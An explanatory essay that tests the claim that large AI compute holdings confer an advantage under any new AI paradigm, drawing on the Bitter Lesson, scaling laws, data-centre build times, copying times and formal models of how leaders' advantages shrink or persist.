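# Whether large compute holdings confer an advantage under every AI paradigm

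## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Compute is the work that chips do to train an AI system, run it and test ways of improving it. The companies with the most capable models also hold very large numbers of chips, and some observers argue that these holdings would still be an advantage if AI methods changed. They reason that AI chips can run many kinds of program and that successful methods have tended to use more computation, so whoever has the most chips when a new method arrives will get the most out of it. The argument builds on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective over 70 years of AI research.

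For rival companies, the answer determines whether a large stock of chips will remain an asset if AI methods change. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as the research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For states, the answer affects how well export controls work. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2026, it has also required licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This policy can hold a rival back for long only if the next AI methods also need many such chips.

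### Compute and the chips that supply it

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Most of this arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer graphics that do many calculations at once. A common yardstick is the H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia that can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second, though in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Epoch AI estimates that 100 H100s running for two months at 30% of their top speed perform about $10^{23}$ FLOP. A thousand would perform about $10^{24}$, the order of magnitude that the Chinese company DeepSeek needed to train DeepSeek-V3. The largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, according to the *International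 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. At the same 30% rate, a run of that size would take tens of thousands of H100s two months.

Small amounts of compute can be rented almost at once, but larger amounts take time as well as money. Epoch AI estimates that a developer who spends between $30 million and $1 billion on GPUs waits about half a year for them, and that a data centre costing around $3 billion, which houses the chips with their power supply, cooling and network, takes one to two years to build. Spending on the scale of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. These delays are one reason existing holdings might matter when methods change. A small developer that discovers a better method cannot acquire as much compute as the largest developers have in the few months before others hear of it.

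"Compute holdings" here means the chips and data centres that a developer owns or has under contract. Ownership alone would be a misleading measure, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their own frontier laboratories get only part of them. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date. An incumbent is a developer with large holdings and a place near the frontier, and an entrant is one with small holdings that is trying to get there.

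Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. Its median figures are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. OpenAI has the largest share, but it is only about 28% of the five-company total, so no developer literally has "most" of the compute. The "largest holdings" can therefore only mean holdings larger than any single rival's.

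### Where a developer's compute goes

A model's training starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but needs further training to be of much practical use. Much of that training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it also uses compute. Reasoning models use more compute for inference than other models because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

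Before committing to a large run, a developer also uses compute to test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the runs that produced released models took only about 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at the three companies for which an estimate was possible. The "training compute" that analysts quote for a model usually covers only the final run. A method may therefore appear to need little compute even though finding it took a great deal, and a follower who already knows what works can skip part of the search.

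Owners can often switch chips between these uses. If a new method made training require far less compute, an incumbent could use its chips for experiments or for serving customers instead. This flexibility is a large part of what people mean when they call compute general-purpose.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many training runs in order to relate compute to performance. They usually measure performance by the loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training; lower is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes the basic form as

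$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the amount of compute, $L_{\infty}$ is the floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, and $A$ sets how far above the floor the curve lies. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly the loss falls toward the floor as compute increases.

An early study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), used a formula without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.054. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.054}$, or about 0.88, a reduction of 12%. Halving the loss would take about 375,000 times the compute. The example shows the shape of the curve but is a less reliable guide to present rates, because fits that leave out the floor can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

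A 12% lower loss could give a model a large lead in practice, or hardly any. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish performance, which improves smoothly, from capabilities such as solving coding problems, which may appear abruptly.

If loss has no floor, the ratio between two developers' losses depends only on the ratio of their compute. A developer with ten times its rival's compute then has a 12% lower loss, whether the two use $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP or a thousand times as much. If there is a floor, the gap shrinks as both losses approach it.

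All of this holds for one method at a time, and only over the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. We can't infer $\alpha$ for an untried method from the curve for today's language models. Large compute holdings keep much of their value if the new method's curve keeps falling at roughly the old rate, but lose it if the curve flattens early. Much of the dispute is about which outcome is more likely.

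### Four sizes of change

In this debate, a paradigm is the main thing developers scale up in a given period, or the main way their models learn. A paradigm shift replaces the existing paradigm or adds a new one. People use the phrase for changes of very different sizes, and the case that large compute holdings confer an advantage is much stronger for small changes.

The mildest change is a more efficient version of the same method. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute. Two years later, according to Pilz and colleagues, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. A method's compute multiplier, which some papers call its "compute-equivalent gain", is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. Mosaic's multiplier was probably below ten, because chips had also become cheaper.

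Developers may also add a training stage and keep the old ones. For example, they added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after pretraining. In this stage, the model practises on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. When developers add a stage, an incumbent can still use its existing chips and base models.

A new learning algorithm that runs on the same chips would be more disruptive. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning skills while in use, might require one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of it among the limitations that existing training approaches may not fully overcome. A new algorithm could make an incumbent's trained models much less valuable, but its chips would keep their value if the algorithm, like present ones, consists of huge numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel.

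The most drastic change is to a method that needs different hardware. The chess system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 depended on deep search with special hardware, as Sutton recalls, and a large number of ordinary computers was not an equal substitute. After such a change, the value of an existing chip fleet depends on its conversion factor, the share of its usefulness that survives, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). An incumbent with a million H100s and a conversion factor of 0.1 would be level with an entrant who had bought the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in the new hardware. The incumbent might still have more money to buy the new machines, but that advantage comes from wealth and would exist without the old chips.

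### Three claims in one

The claim that large compute holdings confer an advantage under every AI paradigm conflates three claims, each stronger than the last: that compute is useful under any method, that more compute gives a lead under any method, and that the largest holdings are enough to keep that lead. Because each claim covers every possible method, no list of past paradigm changes can prove it. Such a list is also a skewed sample, since researchers with plenty of compute have reason to work on methods that benefit from it.

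The first claim is that compute is useful. It would fail if a method reached the frontier, compute beyond what a small developer can afford brought no further improvement, and the idle chips had no other use in experiments or inference. A conversion factor near 0 would also count against it. A new method that matched today's results with a hundredth of the compute would not refute the claim if it kept improving with more, because each chip would have become more productive. This makes the claim hard to refute. It also settles little, because a useful resource does not always put its largest holder ahead, just as the factory with the most electricity is not always the best one.

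The claim is that if two developers both know a method, the one with more compute should end up with the better model. Pilz and colleagues reach this conclusion for efficiency gains that are open to everyone, provided that performance has no ceiling. Near a ceiling, the leader's extra compute adds little and smaller developers catch up, so a ceiling on the tasks people care about would be evidence against a lasting lead. So would a change of method after which developers' ranking by model quality was unrelated to their ranking by compute.

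Experiments can also help test the claim by measuring how a new method's compute multiplier changes with the size of the run. If the multiplier shrinks as runs get larger, the small developer gains most and the lead narrows, but if it grows (a scale-dependent gain), the large developer pulls further ahead. A correlation between compute and model quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers with money and talented staff tend to have both more compute and better models.

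The strongest claim is that the largest compute holdings are enough to keep the lead. It could be refuted by one clear case in which the developer with the largest holdings loses the lead to a smaller rival after a change of method and fails to win it back. This could happen if the incumbent lacked talented researchers. Pilz and colleagues, who generally expect large investors to stay ahead, note that training at scale also requires such researchers and that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model. It could also happen if an entrant kept its method secret, because the incumbent could not then apply its compute to that method.

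The judgment in such a case can depend on the period examined. Suppose an entrant with less compute leads for three months, until incumbents with large holdings copy its method and overtake it. Those holdings didn't guarantee the incumbents an unbroken lead, but they may have restored it. How much the interruption matters depends on what the entrant could do in those three months.

Entrants also copy incumbents, mostly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets an entrant come close to the frontier with little compute. But because it needs a stronger model to learn from, it cannot directly push the frontier forward, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. It therefore shortens the incumbent's lead, and perhaps makes it less profitable, but does not eliminate it.

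The claim is also hard to test because outsiders rarely know who has the largest holdings. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind's between 1.01 and 2.55 million, with 90% confidence in each range. Because these ranges overlap, if one company had overtaken the other at the frontier that winter, outsiders could not have told whether the new leader had more compute.

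## From the bitter lesson to an advantage for incumbents

Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson* for AI researchers, who he thinks keep making the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning. Search means trying many possible moves or solutions, and learning means adjusting a program in response to data or practice. Sutton singles them out because both seem able to use any amount of computation.

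He supports this with four examples from the history of AI. In computer chess, most researchers had tried to program in human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search instead. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Programmers put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, but Go programs succeeded only after they combined large-scale search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns which positions tend to win.

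In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some teams used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. The statistical teams won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers first looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks keep little more than the idea that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture.

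Sutton picked these four cases as prominent examples and did not count the compute-intensive methods that failed. The cases therefore show that the pattern has recurred, but not how often it holds.

He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if their computing power will never grow, in which case using human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But far more computation becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, and the methods that can make use of it then outperform the others.

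### Methods and owners

Sutton says that the winning methods used more computation, but not that the winning teams had the most machines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, reads the lesson as advice to find techniques that use compute most effectively and scalably, which is different from advice to use as much of it as possible. A small laboratory can follow that advice as well as a large one.

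A falling price also helps everyone who buys chips and reduces the value of the chips people already own. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that Epoch AI studied 500 AI computing clusters and found that each year the leading ones had 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip performed 1.6 times as well. At that rate, a three-year-old chip does about a quarter of the work of a new one, since $1.6^3 \approx 4.1$. An entrant buying new chips would need only about a quarter as many to match a three-year-old fleet, although it would save less money if new chips cost more.

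Sutton's explanation covers the improvement in chips. The growth in their number came from spending, and companies differ much more in what they can spend than in the prices they pay. Martin Casado's *Bitter Economics* (2025) argues that extra money and staff often make a traditional software project worse, whereas in AI a fairly small team with enough data and GPUs can turn large amounts of capital into working products. Casado offers no measurements, and he works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which profits if his claim is true. Even if he is right, the advantage he describes comes from having money, which an entrant with rich backers also has. Existing chips give their owner a further advantage only if it takes a long time to turn money into compute.

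### The argument step by step

People who expect incumbents to stay ahead therefore add that incumbents can copy a new method sooner than its inventor can build a comparable data centre. They say the new method will also improve with more compute, so incumbents will move their chips to it, run it on a larger scale than the inventor can, and overtake the inventor.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrated the opening step with numbers. He was defending American export controls on chips, and he runs one of the incumbents, so he had an interest in the conclusion. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If an entrant with $10 million discovers a method with a compute multiplier of 10, its model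 solves 60% of the tasks, as many as the incumbent's $100 million model. Once the incumbent adopts the method, its score rises to 80% if the pattern continues, and the old gap of 20 points returns.

The argument depends on the multiplier being as large at $100 million as at $10 million, which the example assumes without showing. If the new method could never get past 65%, the incumbent's extra $90 million would buy five points. Sutton gives some reason to expect a larger gain, but only for search and learning, not for every method someone may invent. He also grants that building in human knowledge always helps in the short term, so an entrant could lead for a while with a method that gains little from scale.

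Customers might also stop paying for larger models even while scaling still improves them. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) raises the possibility that demand will shift to small models on people's own devices, and that the data-centre boom will resemble the fibre-optic cable bubble of the early 2000s. In that case, incumbents could still train the best models but would struggle to pay for the chips.

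Scott Alexander considers the next step, moving chips to a new method, easy. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he discusses how long human-level AI would be delayed if it required a new paradigm. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on it, came five years later. Alexander attributes most of the wait to scaling up, which the industry has now done. He argues that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier laboratory willing to bet on it can quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

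He also estimates when a new paradigm might come, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will last about as long again. In its usual form, the rule gives something $a$ years old a probability of $a/(a+t)$ of lasting another $t$ years. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important successor is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The rule is crude, but it matters for anyone who counts on today's chips, because if performance per chip kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, a new chip in nine years would match nearly 70 of today's. Any advantage goes to whoever has the largest holdings when the new method arrives, and today's largest owners will be in that position only if they keep buying.

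### Copying time and building time

The usual evidence that copying is fast comes from reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind with similar results, about four months later, in January 2025. OpenAI had shown users only o1's final answers and hidden its reasoning, but keeping such details private gave it little protection.

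But here DeepSeek copied a company with more chips, which is the opposite of what the argument requires. Amodei's explanation was that companies were still spending so little on the new training stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could take part. He called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end as companies began spending hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage. DeepSeek was also not a small laboratory. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and he guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. In an interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he acknowledged that DeepSeek might now be among the companies able to train frontier models.

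Large holdings did not guarantee fast copying either. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, pointed out that Anthropic still offered no reasoning model at the end of January 2025, and added that this gave Amodei a motive to play such models down. Four months is therefore closer to the best case for a copier than to a typical one, and a method that replaced the whole training process, instead of adding a stage to it, would probably take longer to copy.

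Building takes longer still. For the largest sites, which Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and permits, the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, and many should reach full capacity within two years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI had earlier estimated two to three years for an investment of $10 billion to $30 billion. A range of 12 to 24 months is thus reasonable for a fast builder but optimistic for a slow one. A data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

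A simple formula shows how these times combine. Let $C$ be the number of months incumbents need to copy a method once they try, $S$ the months for which the entrant keeps it secret, and $W$ the months for which incumbents know of it but hesitate. Let $B$ be the months from the discovery until the entrant has compute comparable to theirs. The incumbents' head start at full scale is then

$$H = B - (S + W + C)$$

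Both sides still have to do the large training run, so its length cancels out if it is the same for both. When $H$ is negative, the entrant reaches full scale first.

| Case | Incumbents ready (months) | Entrant ready (months) | Incumbents' head start (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents copy at once | 4 | 12 to 24 | 8 to 20 |
| Copying takes a year | 12 | 12 to 24 | 0 to 12 |
| Entrant keeps the method secret for a year | 16 | 12 to 24 | −4 to 8 |
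| All incumbents hesitate for a year | 16 | 12 to 24 | −4 to 8 |
| Entrant began building a year before its discovery | 4 | 0 to 12 | −4 to 8 |
| Entrant can buy enough chips in half a year | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Entrant can rent enough compute immediately | 4 | 0 | −4 |

If copying takes four months, the argument fails only if secrecy and hesitation together last more than eight months for an entrant that builds in a year, or more than 20 months for one that needs two years. It is hard to keep a secret that long while raising $44 billion, because investors want to see results. Once a product is on sale, rivals also know that something new works, even if they don't know how.

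An entrant can avoid this difficulty by ordering its data centre before it has the method. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, remarks in his newsletter *Import AI 436* on the huge infrastructure investments of two such companies, the relatively unknown Poolside and Luma. Either could be partway through construction when it discovers a better method. Building first is also a great risk, since most companies that do so will never find one.

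Renting is quicker, but ordinary cloud services do not reach the necessary scale. According to Epoch AI, these services let customers use hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, which provides roughly a hundredth of the compute in the largest training runs. An entrant on rented chips would therefore need a method that made its compute about 100 times as effective to match those runs, even while no one else had the method. Amodei writes that frontier companies find multipliers of around 10 only "every once in a while".

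Much larger contracts exist, however, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on them. An entrant with a convincing result might persuade a cloud company to rent it chips that are already running, which would cut its building time to months. The outcome would still depend on existing data centres, but the advantage would go to their owners rather than to the AI companies that had been renting from them. The cloud company might also ask for access to the method or buy the entrant, and in that case a large holder of compute would have won without having to copy anything.

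### How the barrier grows with scale

The argument that incumbents have an advantage is stronger when working at the frontier is more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds roughly a year to the time needed to obtain it. Through most of the 2010s, a developer could rent nearly everything it needed to work close to the frontier, so it had to spend almost no time building. The argument would have failed in that period, because an entrant with a better method could have scaled it up before anyone copied it.

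Even in 2024, a very rich entrant could build a large cluster about as quickly as a competitor could follow a new model. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, built its first Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek took about as long to follow o1-preview. Epoch AI called Colossus the largest AI supercomputer it knew of, but 100,000 H100s would be only about 6% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

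The company started on Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025, in an existing warehouse. By 22 August the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling, a fifth of a planned gigawatt. *AI #134*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, puts the possible cost of a part that size at about $10 billion. Entrants can therefore start training before a whole campus is finished. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, SemiAnalysis expected the company to pass Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory in data-centre capacity for a single training cluster by the third quarter of 2025, though it still had to raise the money for the chips. So a newcomer with enough money can join the leading group. Catching the leader is harder. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate for SpaceXAI was still only about a third of the figure for OpenAI.

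Incumbents also keep adding compute while an entrant tries to catch up. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, an entrant that took two years to match OpenAI's present holdings would then have about a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Longer waits for chips and power should slow incumbents too, as Epoch AI expects, and a company building at a tenth of their scale would face shorter waits. The gap in compute might then narrow but remain too wide to close within the copying time.

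### Incumbents that will not switch

Alexander limits his claim to labs willing to bet on the new paradigm. In the same Astral Codex Ten essay, he writes that frontier labs "won't risk" new paradigms as long as larger language models keep giving better results. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while labs tried existing proposals, after which scaling would resume.

Even if incumbents hesitated for a few months and then spent four months copying the new method, the delay would be less than a year, so they would keep their lead in the situation he describes. They would be in more danger if a new method overtook language models that were still improving. They would then have no stall as a warning, and they might dismiss the entrant's early results, which would come from small models. Switching would also take chips from paying customers or from the next conventional model.

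Sutton thinks that such a shift is likely and that people handle it badly. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that large language models use massive computation but also rely on lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He said that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added a scalable method later, but in practice they became locked into relying on human knowledge and lost to more scalable methods. He admitted that he was speculating about the psychological reasons.

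Patel thought that language models could serve as the foundation for learning from experience. If he is right, incumbents can extend their existing models, as they did with reasoning, and have little reason to resist the change. If Sutton is right, they would have to abandon models they have spent billions on, although they could still use their chips.

A company can waste an asset that would have survived a change of paradigm, as Nokia did in mobile phones. When the iPhone appeared in 2007, Nokia was selling more than two and a half times as many phones as Samsung and had the industry's best supply chain and distribution network. Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner’s Curse*, an essay of August 2025, argues that Nokia could have adopted Google's Android software and used those strengths to compete. Nokia kept its own software, partly from pride and partly from fear of losing control.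 Samsung readily copied the iPhone and prospered. Nokia's factories and distributors had a conversion factor near 1, in the terms used here for chips, but they did not save the company. Phones are an imperfect comparison because their makers also depended on outside developers to write apps, and rivals could not copy that support as quickly as AI companies can copy a training method.

An entrant in AI could keep a large lead only if every incumbent hesitated for too long, as Nokia did. Suppose there are five incumbents and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hesitate too long is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. The true chance is higher, because they would be looking at the same evidence and listening to many of the same people. If one does copy the entrant quickly, it need not be the one with the most chips, so incumbents as a group may be safe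 even when the largest is not.

### Whether copying is enough to overtake

An incumbent that copies an entrant's method still has to overtake the entrant, which has kept working. How much compute the entrant's lead is worth depends on how fast methods improve. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that progress in the field was cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about four a year. At that rate, an entrant whose methods are always four months ahead gets $4^{4/12}$, or about 1.6, times as much from each chip as its rivals. A one-year lead is worth a factor of four, and an entrant with a tenth of its rivals' compute needs a lead of about 20 months to match them. This calculation assumes that each improvement helps equally at every scale. If methods improve more slowly than Amodei guessed, the entrant needs a longer lead.

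Few entrants could keep rivals 20 months behind when one company can copy another in four. But the differences in compute among incumbents are much smaller. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI's compute at about 1.5 times Anthropic's. At Amodei's rate, that gap is worth little more than three months of progress in methods. A new idea at Anthropic that took OpenAI four months to copy would have been enough to cancel OpenAI's compute advantage during those months.

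## Formal models of who gains when AI methods improve

An improvement that everyone copies may still help a large developer more than a small one, or the reverse. A few short mathematical models describe how the benefit depends on a developer's size. They rest more on assumptions than on data, so they cannot predict who will gain from the next AI method, but they show what properties that method would need for small developers to catch up.

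### Two effects of one improvement

Pilz and colleagues treat training as two conversions, from money into compute and from compute into performance. An investment of $i$ buys $b$ operations, and those operations produce a model with performance $p$:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function $f_h$ describes how much compute the available hardware supplies per dollar, and $f_a$ describes how well the available algorithms use it. Both improve over time. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that classified the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5.

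When better methods lower the cost of training a program that used to require $1,000, people who could not spend that much can train one, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Anyone who still spends $1,000 can train a better program, which they call the performance effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe had already described both effects for methods that need less data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

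Suppose some capability requires a certain level of performance. As chips and algorithms improve, the largest investor reaches that level first, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually a private individual. By then the largest investor has further capabilities that nobody else has.

Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's co-authors, used the two effects to argue much as Amodei did about DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang expected the gains behind DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, to help companies with larger clusters too. They thought Americans should be glad that DeepSeek had used 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips rather than 200,000 of the newer B200.

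### Why the larger investor stays ahead

If more investment always improves performance, the developer who invests more has the better model at any given time. A shared improvement raises the performance that every developer gets from a given investment, but the larger investor still has the better model. Tucker and colleagues make the same point about data. They argue that a shared gain leaves the ranking of developers unchanged, so it makes no difference in a market where only the ranking matters.

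The result holds even if the new method outperforms the old one only on small budgets. An incumbent that knows both methods can use whichever works better at its own scale, and it can leave some chips idle if using them all would not help. It therefore never has to do worse than an entrant with the same knowledge. However, this reasoning establishes only who is ahead, and the lead could be tiny.

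It also requires equal access to the new method, which real developers often lack. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such discoveries now spread mainly when employees change companies. So far, secrecy has probably protected incumbents more than entrants, because incumbents can afford larger research teams. A small developer without access to the best methods has fewer chips and also gets less from each one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company needed four times the computing power for comparable results, and attributed half of that disadvantage to less efficient use of data.

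A ceiling on performance weakens the result in a different way, because the performance effect fades near the ceiling while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have produced almost no improvement since. The ceiling can also depend on how people use a model. For example, a voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise a few fixed commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

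Finally, both developers must be on the same curve, meaning that equal investment gives them equal performance. They are not if the incumbent has already spent its money on chips poorly suited to the new method or lacks people who can make the method work.

### Why the gap in loss eventually shrinks

Pilz and colleagues first assume constant budgets, then point out that AI companies' investments rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, and that this widens the lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, include such growth from the start and still conclude that the leader's advantage eventually shrinks.

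Their "meek" developer always has $1,000 to spend on training. The leader also starts with $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both follow the same scaling law:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

The 1.7 is the floor, and the loss above it is the reducible loss. Each year, for both developers, chips supply 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. Effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, therefore grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year for the meek developer and 14 for the leader.

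Let $g_s$ be the shared yearly growth factor, $g_i$ the growth factor of the leader's spending and $C_0$ the compute that both start with. The gap in loss after $t$ years is

$$\Delta L(t) = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left[g_s^{-\alpha t} - (g_s g_i)^{-\alpha t}\right]$$

Each term in the brackets is the share of the original reducible loss that one developer still has. Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap opens at first. Once the leader has removed most of its reducible loss, more spending has little left to remove, while the meek developer is still improving. The gap is widest at

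$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(g_s g_i)}{\ln g_s}\right)$$

which comes to about 3.3 years with the values above. Gundlach and colleagues call this the inflection point, although in mathematical terms it is the maximum of the gap. For a developer who kept spending what GPT-2 cost in 2019, they place it in the early to middle 2020s.

| Years | Meek developer's remaining reducible loss | Leader's remaining reducible loss | Gap (percentage points) | Ratio |
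|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3.3 | 49% | 26% | 24 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.7% | 10 | 7.2 |

Between the third and the tenth year, the difference between the two losses falls by more than half, while their ratio almost quadruples. Whether the leader's advantage shrinks or grows therefore depends on which measure is used.

The date of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from older scaling laws, the formula gives a peak at about nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues say about ten. Spending also cannot keep growing 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the leader would spend about $340 million on a training run after ten years and more than $100 trillion after 20. Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping spending growth would make little difference to the gap, because by then the leader gains so little from extra spending.

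The data they had in 2025 only partly supported them. Commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) were converging with the best on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But a low price to users does not mean a model was cheap to train. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. Lynch was more confident when he told MIT Sloan that nobody can expect the largest models "to stay significantly more powerful for long".

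The floor may also apply only partly to current training. It exists in this model because all the language models learn to predict the same body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic training data let a language model learn things that are not in that text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds with these methods.

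### When a small gap in loss matters

Loss is an average over many predictions, so a small difference in loss can hide an important difference between models. For example, few words in a large collection of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them. Small differences also add up over longer texts. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a loss gap of $\Delta L$ per token and a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about $2.65/\Delta L$ tokens. A gap of 0.01 would show up after about 265 tokens, which is less than a page.

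All three of them returned to the question a year later with two colleagues. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers disappears in the long run and "mighty" if it does not. Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$ (given some mild conditions on its shape). The reason is that if one developer's compute grows as $b^t$ and the other's as $a^t$, the difference between their values of $\log\log C$ settles at a constant:

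$$\log\log b^{t} - \log\log a^{t} = \log\!\left(\frac{\log b}{\log a}\right)$$

Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly. The value of $\log\log C$ rises only from 3.97 to 4.09 between $10^{23}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, a range that covers several generations of language models. In practice, then, the gap closes if the measure has a limit and persists otherwise.

Whether larger models keep a noticeable advantage over smaller ones can depend on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks, so performance can't exceed 100% accuracy. The second wants to hand over the longest possible task, and task length has no obvious limit. As models improve, the first engineer will have less and less reason to pay for the largest one, but the second will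 still notice a difference between larger and smaller models.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how accuracy and task length are related. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and cannot correct its mistakes, the longest task it completes with probability $s$ has

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With $s = 0.5$, a model that is 99% accurate manages 69 steps and one that is 99.9% accurate manages 693. A gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy makes the tasks ten times as long.

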